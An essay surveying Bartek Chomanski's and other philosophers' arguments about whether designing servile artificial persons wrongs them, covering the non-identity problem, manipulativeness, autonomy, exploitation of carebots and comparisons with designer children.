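# Bartek Chomanski on the Ethics of Designing AI Minds

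## The question: can a mind be wronged by the way it was designed?

Bartek Chomanski is a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, who works on the philosophy of mind and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Since 2019 he has published several articles on what people would owe to artificial minds if they learned to make them. The central question is whether it would be wrong to build a mind to order, especially one that wants to serve. Much of the difficulty comes from the ethics of bringing new people into existence, where philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act can wrong someone who would not exist without it.

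Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, describes a programmer who builds an artificial person (AP), an artificial agent with human-level abilities and whatever a being needs to matter morally as much as a typical human does. That might be rationality, consciousness, a moral character, or the capacity for caring relationships; Chomanski does not choose among them. The programmer makes this AP servile: its strongest desire is to serve human needs, it can overcome that desire only with great effort, and acting on the desire brings it enormous satisfaction.

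Chomanski adds that both the needs and the AP's means of meeting them are innocent. So the servant does nothing bad, is not miserable, and could in principle stop. Any remaining wrong must lie in the design.

All sides are debating whether it would be wrong to build a servile AP if someone could build an AP. Their arguments don't assume that such beings are on the way. Chomanski does think the topic is less fanciful than it looks, and points to the 2022 controversy over whether Google's language model LaMDA was conscious. Most people rejected the idea, but he treats the episode as a possible sign of what is to come.

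### Walker against Petersen

Chomanski joined a small dispute that Mark Walker had opened in 2006 with *Mary Poppins 3000s of the World Unite*, an essay on a robot nanny. Walker's nanny is built with one highest goal, to look after your children, and it begs to be let into your house. Walker calls it a "happy slave" and argues that its makers have robbed it of autonomy, which he defines as "the ability to decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing". Chomanski draws two possible harms from this literature. The designer dictates the servant's life plan, and also holds the servant below what a person with its capacities would normally achieve.

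Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, took the other side, alone at first. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defended building non-human persons who are designed to want to do the jobs humans dislike. He set two limits. First, the servants must not be slaves. He holds that slavery is always wrong, but that it means forcing someone to work against their will, and these servants are willing. Second, they must be designed "from scratch". He grants that it is plainly wrong to take an existing person and overwrite their desires with servile ones they would have rejected.

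Four years later Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, restated the defence using an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. The first button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary infant, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. The next produces the same sort of mind in metal and plastic, and it is hard to see why the material should matter. Another row makes people with improved desires, such as someone who is never tempted by tobacco or someone who craves mathematics. Parents spend years trying to instil tastes like these. A later button makes a person who loves nothing more than making others happy, and the last ones make nannies, drivers, sewage workers and launderers. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to press some of these buttons has to explain how the first forbidden one differs from the last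 acceptable one.

Petersen uses evolution to answer the objection that designed desires are not free. Suppose that hundreds of millions of years from now, natural selection has produced humans with an inborn passion for art or science. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. But the Person-o-Matic could build a molecular duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved human is free and the duplicate is not, then freedom depends on how someone came to exist, even when nothing else about them differs. *The ethics of designing people* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) summarizes the underlying idea that evolution has "programmed" us too, only slowly and indirectly.

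Petersen responds to both of Walker's harms. He argues that an AP can reflect on its desires and reject them, much as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, and that if it does, nobody may make it carry on. We also don't use the AP as a mere means, which Kant forbade, because it pursues its own ends when it does our washing. On wasted potential, Petersen turns to John Stuart Mill, who ranked pleasures by what people who have tried both prefer. An AP that had tried both laundry and Shakespeare might well prefer laundry, which would make laundry the higher pleasure for it by Mill's test.

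The duplicate argument is less secure than it looks. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) holds that autonomy depends partly on history. He borrows two characters from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, and Beth is not, until her dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. They now have much the same minds, yet only Ann seems to be running her own life. So having much the same mind as an autonomous person does not guarantee autonomy. But Beth already had a character for the dean to overwrite, and Petersen has already conceded cases like hers. Bales therefore also needs to claim that designing a new person's agency specifically to serve one's own wishes disrespects that agency, even if there was nothing to overwrite. The servant Bales has in mind is also more extreme than Chomanski's, because all its desires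 are tied to its service.

The argument has a second weak spot. A reconstruction of Petersen's case on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies starts from the premise that it is not wrong for a person to have their deepest desires satisfied. An AP could have the deepest desire to serve, and we could give it the chance, so the reconstruction concludes that it is not wrong to create such an AP. But a premise about satisfying a desire doesn't justify planting one. It may be kind to praise a child who craves praise, and still unkind to have made the child crave it. Petersen's strongest argument is that the servant's case differs from the child's because we cannot say who lost out.

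### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit gave the puzzle its best-known treatment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For the servile AP it can be set out like this:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves that individual worse off, on balance, than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the designer had not chosen servile desires, this servant would never have existed. The designer would have built nothing, or would have built someone else.
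3. The servant's life is worth living, so existing is no worse for it than never existing.
4. Therefore the choice of servile desires does not leave the servant worse off (from 2 and 3).
5. Therefore the choice does not wrong the servant (from 1 and 4).

Suppose one button creates an artificial person who loves laundry, another creates one who loves sculpture, and a sculptor's life is richer. If we press the first button, Petersen argues, the launderer can't complain that we denied it the richer life, because the other button would have produced a different person and the launderer would have gained nothing. Brainwashing an existing sculptor into loving laundry is different because it pushes the same individual into a worse life. That is why Petersen insists on design from scratch.

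Premise 3 does not hold of every possible AP, and Petersen accordingly rules out buttons for predictably miserable lives. Chomanski's stipulation of enormous satisfaction is meant to secure it here. (Some philosophers think existence and non-existence cannot be compared at all in point of well-being. On their view the servant still cannot be worse off for having been made.)

The reasoning excuses some people we might want to blame. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise, she would never have married the king, and her first child, if she had one, would have been someone else. So if the child's life is worth living, the promise harmed nobody. Petersen admits that this is "surely counterintuitive".

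Petersen also recognizes that step 5 doesn't show that the choice is permissible. If we can press only one button, perhaps we ought to press the sculptor's, because more well-being is better than less, whoever has it. But suppose we can press both. Then creating the launderer displaces nobody and only adds a contented life to the world. If that is wrong because better lives are possible, he argues, then we should also try to prevent the birth of animals, and only people who can expect to give their children the very best lives should have children.

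Petersen acknowledged a problem with this defence in the 2007 paper. The claim that it is fine to add a contented but limited life is the most controversial step towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the view that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this hard to accept but had no solution, and Petersen doesn't have one either.

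Bales challenges a stronger version of the first premise, the "person-affecting principle", on which an act is impermissible only if it leaves someone worse off. Everyday cases count against both. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody is worse off for it. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, can wrong her even if the meal leaves her no worse off. These examples refute the premise as a general claim, but they are less helpful in the servant's case, because the wife already had a choice for her husband to override, while the servant had none before it was created.

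A closer case is Gregory Kavka's 1982 example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child's life will be better than no life, and without the sale the child would not exist. Bales thinks the couple act impermissibly, and it is hard to disagree. To explain why, he uses the philosopher Smolkin's 1999 account, which holds that creating someone wrongs them if their life will lack one of the central goods that flourishing requires, such as autonomy.

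Unlike Kavka's child, who will live under compulsion, the servile AP will spend its life doing what it most wants to do, and could with effort stop. The two cases are parallel only if willing service itself destroys autonomy, and Bales's argument that it does rests on assumptions about autonomy that he describes as controversial. Kavka's case still shows that we can't conclude that a maker did a being no wrong just because the being's life is worth living.

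### One machine, two programs

Premise 2 is easiest to believe when the two possible servants would share nothing. But suppose a finished robot body stands in the factory with no program loaded, and the technician can install either a program that would produce a sculptor or one that would produce a launderer. It is natural to say that the body could have been either. If the AP simply is the body, premise 2 is false, because the same individual would have existed whichever program the technician chose. We can then ask whether it is worse off with the one it got.

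Petersen considers this case in an endnote and grants that if the AP is the body, pressing the laundry button could harm the AP. He then tries to show that this view is absurd, because it implies that the AP existed before anyone programmed it and that taking the blank body apart would also harm the AP.

That argument is too quick. Someone who identifies the AP with its body can say that the body existed first and became a person later, when the program began to run. Many people similarly believe that each of us is an organism that existed for some time before it could think, though they disagree about whether destroying such an organism early on would harm it. The view may be mistaken, but raising an unwelcome question about dismantling blank robots does not show that it is.

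A deeper problem is that nobody has a settled account of what an artificial thinker would be. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) asks whether it would be the computer, part of the computer, the program running on it, or something else, and notes that philosophers have hardly discussed this. If the thinker is the computer, premise 2 fails in the factory case, but if it is the program, premise 2 seems much more plausible, since a different program would be a different thinker.

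Even then it does not hold for every change of design. Petersen reasons that any time before the AP's desires existed was also a time before the AP existed. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the same AP could not have begun life with somewhat different desires. To show that, he needs the further claim that an AP's first desires are essential to its identity. This claim is plausible when we compare a launderer with a sculptor, but much less plausible if the designer could have kept everything else and reduced the desire to serve by a tenth. In stating an objection he goes on to reject, Bales says that a non-servile system would presumably be a different system because its psychology would be "radically different", but a small adjustment would not change its psychology radically.

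So it may sometimes be true that the same servant, and not a replacement, could have had other desires. That alone wouldn't prove harm. Walker's side would still have to show that the servile life is worse, and the servant in Chomanski's case is deeply satisfied with that life. The old disputes about autonomy and higher pleasures would have to be settled after all. Petersen admits that he cannot always shake the feeling that something here is "ethically fishy".

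Chomanski objects to the designer's manipulativeness, which he considers a character flaw even if no one is harmed. He does not try to prove harm, and calls Petersen's defence "quite convincing" on that point. He says it is not obvious that servile design harms anyone, provided the artificial person's life is worth living.

### Chomanski's articles on artificial minds

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, carries abstracts of the articles that bear on the subject. Each starts from a different question:

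- 2019, *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*: is it unethical to create artificial agents with human-level intelligence and program them to be obedient servants?
- 2021, *Anti-natalism and the creation of artificial minds*, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*: must people who oppose the creation of conscious machines also oppose having children?
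- 2021, *If robots are people, can they be made for profit?*, in *AI and Ethics*: could a company build APs for commercial gain without doing something morally reprehensible?
- 2021, *Liability for Robots*, in *Philosophy and Technology*: who should be liable for what an autonomous machine does, if the machine may have interests of its own?
- 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*, in *Science and Engineering Ethics*: what ethical problems follow from the vulnerability of sims, conscious minds made by copying the structure of a brain into software?
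- 2023, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*: if it is wrong to build servile APs, should it also be a crime?

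## Manipulativeness: a wrong that needs no harm

Chomanski objects to the designer's attitude in his 2019 article on designing people to serve. He first concedes a good deal to his opponents, and his objection depends on neither harm nor the AP's loss of autonomy.

### What Chomanski concedes

Chomanski accepts that servile APs could do more good than harm. He compares them to immigrants, who also add workers to an economy, and economists disagree about how much newcomers hurt the workers already there. If the economists who favour immigration are right, a society might gain on balance from artificial workers too. Chomanski needs only the possibility of a net benefit, because he wants to show that building servile APs would be wrong even then.

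He adds some details that make the case more favourable. Employers often have to pay people extra to take dangerous jobs, and an AP that longed for such a job wouldn't demand the extra money. Many countries deny political rights to immigrants, so Chomanski suggests that it need not be especially unfair to keep APs out of politics or off public assistance. This defence is weak, since the immigrants may have a fair complaint too, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

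He also concedes that, on some accounts of autonomy, a servile AP could be fully autonomous, provided its makers gave it a real capacity to reflect on its motives and possibly change them. This condition follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who tied being a person to the ability to reflect on one's own desires. Chomanski grants that on a historical account like Mele's, where the origin of a desire matters, the AP might not be autonomous. He sets that account aside and looks at threats to autonomy in the AP's present state of mind.

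### The argument

Chomanski takes his central idea from the philosopher Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness*, an address about the character trait of being manipulative. The manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others do what he wants. Baron follows Aristotle in placing virtue between two extremes, so she takes seriously the idea that people can also err in the opposite direction. The virtuous person steers others to the right degree, by the right means and toward the right ends.

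Chomanski's argument can then be set out in five steps:

1. To make a servile AP, programmers give it a desire so strong that it will almost certainly choose a life of service.
2. In doing so they assume that the choice of its life is theirs to make. They cut its realistic options to about one, and they ignore its capacity to respond to reasons.
3. Being willing to arrange another's choices to that extent is manipulativeness.
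4. It is wrong to do something that cannot help expressing this vice.
5. Therefore it is wrong to make a servile AP.

The words "cannot help" in step 4 matter because a bad motive doesn't always make an act wrong. A surgeon who cares only about the fee does nothing wrong by operating, because another surgeon could perform the same operation out of concern for the patient. Chomanski thinks servile design is different, since nobody could do it on purpose without presuming to decide how the AP will live.

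That seems right about whoever decides that the AP should be servile, even if they mean well. A father who schemes to get his son into medical school for the son's own good may still be manipulative. The claim is less clear for an employee who writes only part of the code. Chomanski allows that in some cases the programmers may not be manipulative themselves, though they take part in a manipulative enterprise.

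Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and why it is objectionable, so Chomanski starts with an example he expects everyone to accept as manipulation, a highly effective subliminal message. He admits that such messages belong more to thought experiments than to real life. Suppose a company flashed a few words on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, and almost everyone in the audience came out longing to be a butler. Even if they loved the work and could still think it over and quit, the company would have manipulated them, because it bypassed their judgement and gave them no reasons. Programmers who give an AP a desire to serve also bypass its judgement.

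Unlike an unbuilt AP, the audience had plans of their own before the film. So the comparison supports Chomanski's argument only if the company's readiness to bypass people's judgement is bad in itself, apart from any damage to their existing plans.

### Why the non-identity problem does not apply

None of Chomanski's five steps depends on how well off the servant is or on who would have existed in its place, so the designer cannot use the non-identity problem to rebut them. Chomanski therefore lists manipulativeness separately from the harm objections in his 2023 article.

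Suppose some programmers specify a perfect butler and try to create it, but the power fails. No AP ever exists, so they have manipulated nobody. But they were willing to determine someone's whole life to suit themselves, and if that willingness is a vice, they have it whether or not the attempt succeeds.

This makes the objection hard to refute but leaves open how serious the wrong is. Maciej Musiał, a philosopher who has examined Chomanski's argument in detail, points out that on Baron's account manipulativeness is always objectionable but sometimes justified, particularly when it prevents significant harm. That matters for the dangerous jobs Chomanski mentions. If servile APs that longed to fight fires would save the lives of human firefighters, building them might be manipulative and still be the right thing to do.

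Chomanski adds that the attitude can corrupt the designer's character. Musiał thinks this plausible and suggests that someone who gets used to treating APs this way may start to treat animals and humans the same way. If so, servile design would harm third parties. Whether habits carry over like this is an empirical question, which people have long debated in the case of violent video games.

### Eighty times in a hundred

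Chomanski asks how easily an AP must be able to resist its desire to serve for its designer not to be manipulative. He considers an AP that would choose the servile life in only 80 cases out of 100, then asks about 60 and 51. His intuition is that designing the AP in the 80 case is still manipulative, but he admits that any threshold may be arbitrary.

An arbitrary threshold isn't a fatal problem. Some people are old, even though nobody can say on which birthday a person becomes old. Baron's account also leads us to expect a vague threshold, since "too much" steering is a matter of degree. A designer who aims at 60 could be less manipulative than one who aims at 80.

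A worse problem is that the percentage alone doesn't measure how much the designer has steered the AP. We also need to know what the AP would have done without the steering. Suppose an AP has twenty careers open to it and no leaning toward any of them. It would choose service about 5% of the time, so a designer who raises the figure to 51% has steered it a great deal. If it had only two careers to choose from, it would already choose service about half the time, and raising the figure to 51% would barely steer it.

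The designer's aim matters too, even when the results are the same. One programmer might want a servant, but only manage to design a mind that would choose to spend its life helping others in 80 cases out of 100. Another might want to create a kind person and end up with the same figure.

Chomanski's remarks about immortal APs fit this reading. If an AP lives forever and every possibility eventually occurs, every servile AP will at some point choose not to serve. Chomanski still finds it manipulative to build APs to be servile. He can say so because the designers' attitude would be the same however the AP eventually behaves.

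The argument depends heavily on intuition, and intuitions differ. Chomanski reports that a large proportion of his students firmly support designing servile AIs when they first encounter the question. They might change their minds after hearing the argument, but he can't assume that people will see the vice.

### Can anyone design a person without manipulativeness?

Musiał agrees with Chomanski about servile APs but thinks the argument applies much more widely. He traces the manipulativeness of servile design to the strength of the AP's desire to serve and its lack of other desires that the designers did not choose. He then asks what happens when the desire to serve is weaker and the AP has more desires that the designers did not choose.

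Musiał's example is the kind of AP that Chomanski later proposed companies might make for profit. It would have broad abilities and a life outside work, and it could change employers or stop working altogether. Musiał thinks its makers would still be manipulative, though less so, because they make money only if the AP wants to work, so they make sure it does. He says the same about a designed passion for the piano or for mathematics.

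An obvious objection is that parents and teachers would then be manipulative too. Musiał replies that they can explain and persuade, which respects a child's ability to reason. Programmers who install a desire can't ask the AP anything first. He concludes that anyone who intentionally designs an AP's desires is manipulative, unless the AP could not be a person without those desires.

Musiał sees two ways for designers to avoid this wrong. They could give the AP no inborn desires, or they could let an algorithm pick its desires at random. If they use an algorithm, the designers must be unable to predict the result, and the algorithm must not itself be a person, or it would be guilty in their place. The AP would also need to be able to reconsider and change its desires, at least as far as humans can.

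A fair lottery might produce an AP that wants to make others suffer. On Musiał's account, excluding that desire from the lottery would be manipulative, though he accepts that it might still be justified. If we left the desire in, we would have to rely on upbringing to restrain the AP, as we do with humans. Either way, these APs would be about as unpredictable as our own children, and Musiał does not claim that we ought to make them.

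Musiał takes the argument too far. On Baron's account, the right amount of steering need not be zero. Someone who leaves a taste for cruelty out of a new mind seems careful, and it's odd to call them manipulative. Musiał says the steering is excessive because the designers could have avoided it, but plenty of avoidable influence is not excessive. The lottery also bypasses the AP's ability to reason, just as completely as a programmer does, and the only difference is that nobody chose the outcome.

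The lottery is also easy to abuse. A company could draw desires at random for a million APs and sell only the servile ones, getting servants without designing their desires.

Bales, writing about autonomy rather than manipulativeness, suggests a better place to draw the line. He doubts that intentional design is a problem in itself, and says his own autonomy would not suffer if a creator god had designed him. He suspects that a designed person can be autonomous if the designer chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. A similar test would suit Baron's account, in which the ends toward which we steer people matter. By that test, a designer could leave out cruelty without being manipulative, but designing an AI to be a butler would be harder to defend.

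### Bales on what servitude does to autonomy

Bales thinks Chomanski was too quick to concede that servile APs could be autonomous. He notes that Chomanski mentions accounts of autonomy that suggest otherwise but soon sets them aside, and he builds on those accounts. He thinks autonomy depends on a person's history, their relationships with other people, and what they want.

An example from the philosopher Thomas Hill illustrates the disagreement. In 1973, Hill described a wife utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants to see. According to Bales, Chomanski attributes any loss of autonomy in such cases to obsessiveness, while Bales attributes it to the servility itself. Bales seems to be right. A pianist who thinks of nothing but practice is obsessive, but the ambition is her own. The wife in Hill's example could defer to her husband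 calmly and still not seem to be running her own life.

Bales argues that a willing servant's desires are derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and all its other desires likewise derive from human wishes. The humans' desires don't derive from the servant's, since their lives are about other things. He thinks someone who lives like this fails to respond to their own value, and so lacks the self-respect that autonomy requires.

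This charge doesn't apply to an AP that simply loves vacuuming, because it doesn't vacuum for anyone's sake. Here Bales appeals to the desire's origin instead, arguing that if the AP loves vacuuming because that suited its maker, its autonomy is impaired whatever the desire is about.

Petersen gives the example of labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving, partly to help hunters. Few of us think the breeders did anything seriously wrong. Bales answers that labradors have many desires that have nothing to do with us, and often want to keep fetching after their owners have had enough. They are also much less sophisticated than humans, so it takes less to respect their kind of agency. Chomanski can use this reply too, because dogs can't reason about what work to do, so a breeder can hardly disregard their capacity to do so.

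Bales also uses Mele's idea that a maker compels a desire if the creature cannot in practice get rid of it. The servants he considers have no other desires that might conflict with their desire to serve, so they cannot get rid of it. But he accepts that an AP with a wider range of desires might keep its autonomy if it could shed many of them or had developed them for itself. An AP that turns down service in 20 cases out of 100 could well meet this description. Chomanski can still object to its makers, because his argument does not depend on showing that it lacks autonomy.

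### VandenHombergh on exploitation

Jonathon VandenHombergh, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, makes a similar case about artificial friends in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026). He argues that users shouldn't befriend "carebots", companions that really do care about their users. Unlike Chomanski, he thinks the machine itself is the victim.

A carebot wants to be your friend because its designers made it that way, without persuading it of anything. They also had to give it the ability to want something else, since its affection would mean little otherwise, but they made sure it would use this ability only in your favour. VandenHombergh says they "rigged" it. You take advantage of an unjust arrangement when you enjoy the friendship, which is what he means by exploitation.

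He illustrates this with a new version of *Romeo and Juliet*. The Capulets want to end the feud, so they raise the infant Juliet to love Romeo. They tell her stories about his heroism and leave flattering paintings of him around the house. She grows up loving him sincerely. Romeo finds out how they did it and proposes anyway. VandenHombergh holds that her family treated her unjustly and that Romeo exploits her.

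The analogy is good, but Juliet would have existed without the plan and might have loved someone else, while a carebot might not have existed at all.

Education looks like rigging too, since teachers use repetition to push children toward wanting some things and not others. VandenHombergh answers that teachers do this for the child's good, at least ideally, whereas designers rig the carebot for your good. Designers might instead build a carebot that longs for a friend, so that your friendship is good for it, but he finds it odd to rig something for its own good when we also decide what its good will be. The same objection applies to Petersen's contented launderer.

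VandenHombergh imagines a company that makes billions of different carebots for each user, so that one of them is bound to like the user by chance. He thinks befriending that carebot would still seem exploitative. This favours his approach, which can explain what is wrong with the company that draws desires at random and sells only the servants.

VandenHombergh's conclusion is harder to accept when the carebot already exists. It wants your friendship and may be sad without it. He compares befriending it to buying clothes from a sweatshop. The clothes are already made, but if everyone buys them, the system continues. That is a good reason not to buy a carebot, but not much reason to ignore one already living in your house. He allows that if yours were the only carebot there would ever be, perhaps you shouldn't deprive it of its purpose.

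Because VandenHombergh says the carebot is wronged, he has to face the non-identity problem, which Chomanski could avoid. He doesn't claim to solve it, but he asks us to imagine a person bred to love working without pay and to hate being paid. This worker enjoys the job and is probably better off than if they had never existed. VandenHombergh thinks the worker is still the victim of an injustice. If a moral theory implies otherwise, he says, the theory is mistaken, even if we have no better one to replace it.

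This case is closer to the servile AP than Kavka's child was, because nobody forces the worker to do anything. But the worker is more or less a servile AP made of flesh, so anyone who agrees with Petersen about the AP may say the same about the worker, and the case can't do much to persuade them. Petersen considered engineered human servants in 2007 and replied that few ethical views can easily explain what would be wrong with making them. VandenHombergh trusts his own judgement about the case without an explanation. Readers who don't share that judgement could still accept Chomanski's complaint about the breeder, since it doesn't require the worker to have been wronged.

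## Designer minds and designer children

Anyone who bred workers to love unpaid labour would be designing human beings, and people already argue about how far parents may go in designing their children. Fertility clinics can test embryos before implanting them, and future parents may be able to choose genes that influence a child's temperament. If it is permissible for parents to choose what their child will be like, is it permissible for a programmer to do the same for an artificial person?

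A search found neither the text nor the abstract of Chomanski's *What's Wrong with Designer AI Minds?*, so his side of the comparison comes from his 2023 article on artificial persons and the criminal law.

### What parents may choose

Defenders of procreative liberty hold that people should be free to decide whether to have children without state interference. Some extend this freedom to how people have children, including which traits they select. A couple who carry the gene for a fatal disease may be willing to have a child only if they can avoid passing it on, so the freedom to have children is worth little to them without the freedom to select traits. The argument is weaker for a couple who would have a child anyway but would prefer a tall one.

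A company could argue in the same way that the freedom to build APs would be useless without the freedom to choose their desires, because nobody would pay to build an AP that might turn out to want anything. But procreative liberty only limits what the state may forbid. A woman who has a baby to annoy her ex-husband is within her rights but still behaves badly. Even if makers of APs had the same liberty as parents, building a servile one could still be wrong.

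A company that claims the same freedom as a parent can't reasonably refuse the duties that come with being one. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza wrote in 2015 that the creators of AIs would probably owe them something like what a parent owes a child, or a god its creatures. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) extends their comparison, adding that good parents want their children to live good lives, not merely to be useful or compliant.

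The comparison can also raise a problem for critics of artificial minds. If they object that an AP never agreed to exist, they have to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out having children.

### Ronald and the farm

Chomanski adapts an example of Petersen's. Old McDonald and his wife Wendy conceive a son, Ronald, only so that he will help on their farm and eventually inherit it. From an early age they instil in him whatever they think will make him an obedient farmworker. If he chose another career, they would grumble but let him go. Chomanski accepts that they may be acting immorally.

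Their neighbour Denny finds out and kidnaps Ronald, either to raise him herself or to give him to friends she considers excellent parents. She threatens to shoot the McDonalds if they try to stop her. In another version, she kidnaps the McDonalds and locks them in her barn for a year, telling them that they have implicitly denied their son's moral status.

Chomanski expects us to agree that Denny goes much too far, whatever the McDonalds have done. Because the criminal law also relies on threats and force, he infers that criminalizing this way of raising Ronald would be excessive too.

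In Chomanski's next version of the case, the McDonalds instead give Ronald an "obedience gene" and an "enjoyment gene", which make it very likely, though not certain, that he will do as he's told and like farming. This time Denny kidnaps Ronald and puts him up for adoption by parents who will give him a decent choice of careers and counteract his inborn obedience. Chomanski thinks the kidnapping is still excessive, even if Ronald would be better off. The genetic version looks a lot like programming an AP, and he concludes that the state shouldn't criminalize such programming either.

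The kidnapping test is less convincing than the example. Suppose Denny locks up another neighbour for a year because he cheated on his taxes. She acts wrongly, but it doesn't follow that tax fraud should be legal. We object partly because she has no authority to punish him.

Chomanski anticipates this, saying of a similar case that the kidnapper's acts would look just as violent if the kidnapper were a police chief enforcing the law of a liberal democracy. He may well be right, since few people would want a police chief to jail the McDonalds. But then the argument depends on our reaction to the police chief, and the example of Denny adds nothing to it. Chomanski also argues that milder penalties don't avoid the problem, because anyone who keeps ignoring them will eventually face force. But the same is true of parking fines, which hardly anyone considers barbaric.

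Denny also breaks up a family, which a ban on servile APs need not do, since it could prevent the AP from being created. A closer comparison would be a law that stops clinics from selling the obedience gene. Britain already forbids fertility clinics to select an embryo's sex except for medical reasons, and people can think that law mistaken without thinking it resembles kidnapping. So the farm case gives us a good reason not to jail the McDonalds, but much less reason to leave the clinic alone. A company that builds servile APs is at least as much like the clinic as like the parents.

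### The right to an open future

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a stronger complaint against parents like the McDonalds, arguing that children have a right to an open future. In his view, adults must protect some of a child's choices until the child is old enough to make them. Parents who settle a son's career in advance may violate this right even if he never objects. Feinberg thought the state could intervene under the doctrine of *parens patriae*, which lets it act as guardian for people who can't protect themselves. Chomanski admits that this makes the case for intervention much stronger.

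His first reply is that philosophers dispute whether the right exists, and that even if it does, it may not justify force. Article 13 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, gives children freedom of expression, but nobody expects the state to punish parents who say "shut up and do your homework".

His second reply applies only to APs and begins with a puzzle that Feinberg himself raised. We might try to respect a child's autonomy by raising it in a way that it will later approve of, but what it later approves of depends partly on how we raise it. If the McDonalds succeed in teaching Ronald to farm, he will be glad as an adult that they did, and if they had successfully raised him to play the violin, he would be glad of that instead. Any successful upbringing therefore seems to count as respecting the child's autonomy.

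Feinberg's solution is that a newborn already has "a kind of rudimentary character". It has a temperament and an inherited potential for certain talents, so it has some say in its own shaping from the start. Parents can respect or ignore a baby's restlessness or good ear, for example. Chomanski points out that an AP may have no such character. If it has no dispositions until its programmers choose them, their choices can't go against its existing dispositions. By Feinberg's own reasoning, it is hard to see how the right could cover such an AP.

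Chomanski says this only of "at least some" APs, and he needs the qualification. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a sim named Emma in about 2080. OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and the result is at first too disordered to have beliefs or desires. After much trial and error, Emma begins to think coherently. OpenMind then has to make her safe, partly by modifying her goals. By then Emma has a character that OpenMind didn't specify in advance, and modifying her goals could override it. If APs can have a right to an open future at all, Emma is a good candidate.

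The argument has an odd consequence even for an AP that programmers specify completely. When the McDonalds choose two of Ronald's genes, they leave the rest of his nature to chance, and he might still want to travel. If they instead chose every gene to suit the farm, Ronald would have no native character independent of their decisions, apart from accidents of development. By Chomanski's reasoning, he would then lose most of his claim to an open future because his parents had closed his future so thoroughly.

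That seems backwards. Feinberg could avoid this result by saying that the right protects whatever power of choice a person will eventually have, wherever their character comes from. The fully designed Ronald will be able to compare different lives, and his parents have made sure that he will choose farming. The same would be true of a servile AP. But Feinberg would then need another answer to his puzzle, because this Ronald will approve of everything his parents did.

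### Whom does the designer manipulate?

The point about unbuilt minds seems to be a problem for Chomanski too. In 2019 he called designers manipulative partly because they ignore the AP's capacity to respond to reasons. In 2023 he said they can't interfere with its capacities, because it has none until they program it. But if the capacity to respond to reasons doesn't exist yet, it is unclear how designers can ignore it.

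The two claims are compatible. A grandmother might leave money in trust for her unborn grandchildren on condition that they become dentists. She has nobody to manipulate when she signs, but she is already trying to control other people's lives. She knows that her grandchildren will be able to think for themselves about their careers, and she wants to settle the matter first. Programmers also know that an AP will be able to think for itself.

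The grandmother is easier to fault, though, because her grandchildren will have inclinations of their own, which the trust may work against. An AP's inclinations come from its programmers, so the only remaining charge is that the programmers have presumed to make a decision that belongs to the person who will live with it.

Chomanski can still call that a vice, but it looks like a milder one. In 2023 he argues that programming an AP is not like slipping a student a mind-control pill, because the pill overrides a mind that already has a history. If that makes the pill a poor comparison, then his 2019 comparison to subliminal messages is poor for the same reason. Without it, he may persuade fewer people that the designer is manipulative.

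Bales objects to servile design even when there is nothing to override. He discusses the Deltas, a servant caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* whose rulers start moulding them before birth. Bales thinks that treating the Deltas as mere tools for other people's desires seems to impair their autonomy. He admits that the example mixes several moral considerations. One of them is propaganda, which works on Deltas who already exist, so one can't tell from the novel how much of the wrong lies in the original design.

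### Instilling values instantly

It takes years to bring up a child, while a programmer might install a full set of values in a moment. Chomanski argues that this difference in speed is morally irrelevant, adapting an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about uploading a mind to a computer.

Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons in someone's brain with synthetic parts that do the same job, at a rate of 1% of the brain per month. He argues that the same person would exist at the end. No small increase in speed would change that, so the person should also survive if the replacement happens all at once.

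Chomanski adapts a thought experiment about neurons to values. Suppose someone instils values in another person at 1% of the full set per month, which takes eight years and four months, and we judge whether this was wrong. It would be odd to change our judgment if the 1% had been added every twenty days, every week, or every day. No particular speed seems to make the conduct worse, so he sees nothing morally special about instilling the values instantly.

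But small differences can add up. Drinking a bottle of whisky over a month will probably do little harm, while drinking it in one go may be fatal, even though no single minute separates the safe pace from the deadly one.

A more serious problem is that a child can use the values he already has to resist new ones. If Ronald learns honesty at six, he may ask at twelve why his father waters down the milk. In Chomanski's slow process, the person acquires each value on schedule, whatever they think of it, so the process is slow programming and not much like bringing up a child. At most, the argument shows that fast and slow programming should be judged alike, and a critic can accept that and condemn both.

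Chomanski considers a related worry from a 2020 paper by Schwitzgebel and Garza. They think some self-sacrificing values need the right history, in which the person had a chance to reflect and discover what it really cares about. One of their examples is the Sun Probe, a conscious robot that wants above all to sacrifice itself gathering data about the sun. Chomanski answers that the people in his own examples needn't have reflected either, and that the probe could reflect on its values later and decide whether to endorse them.

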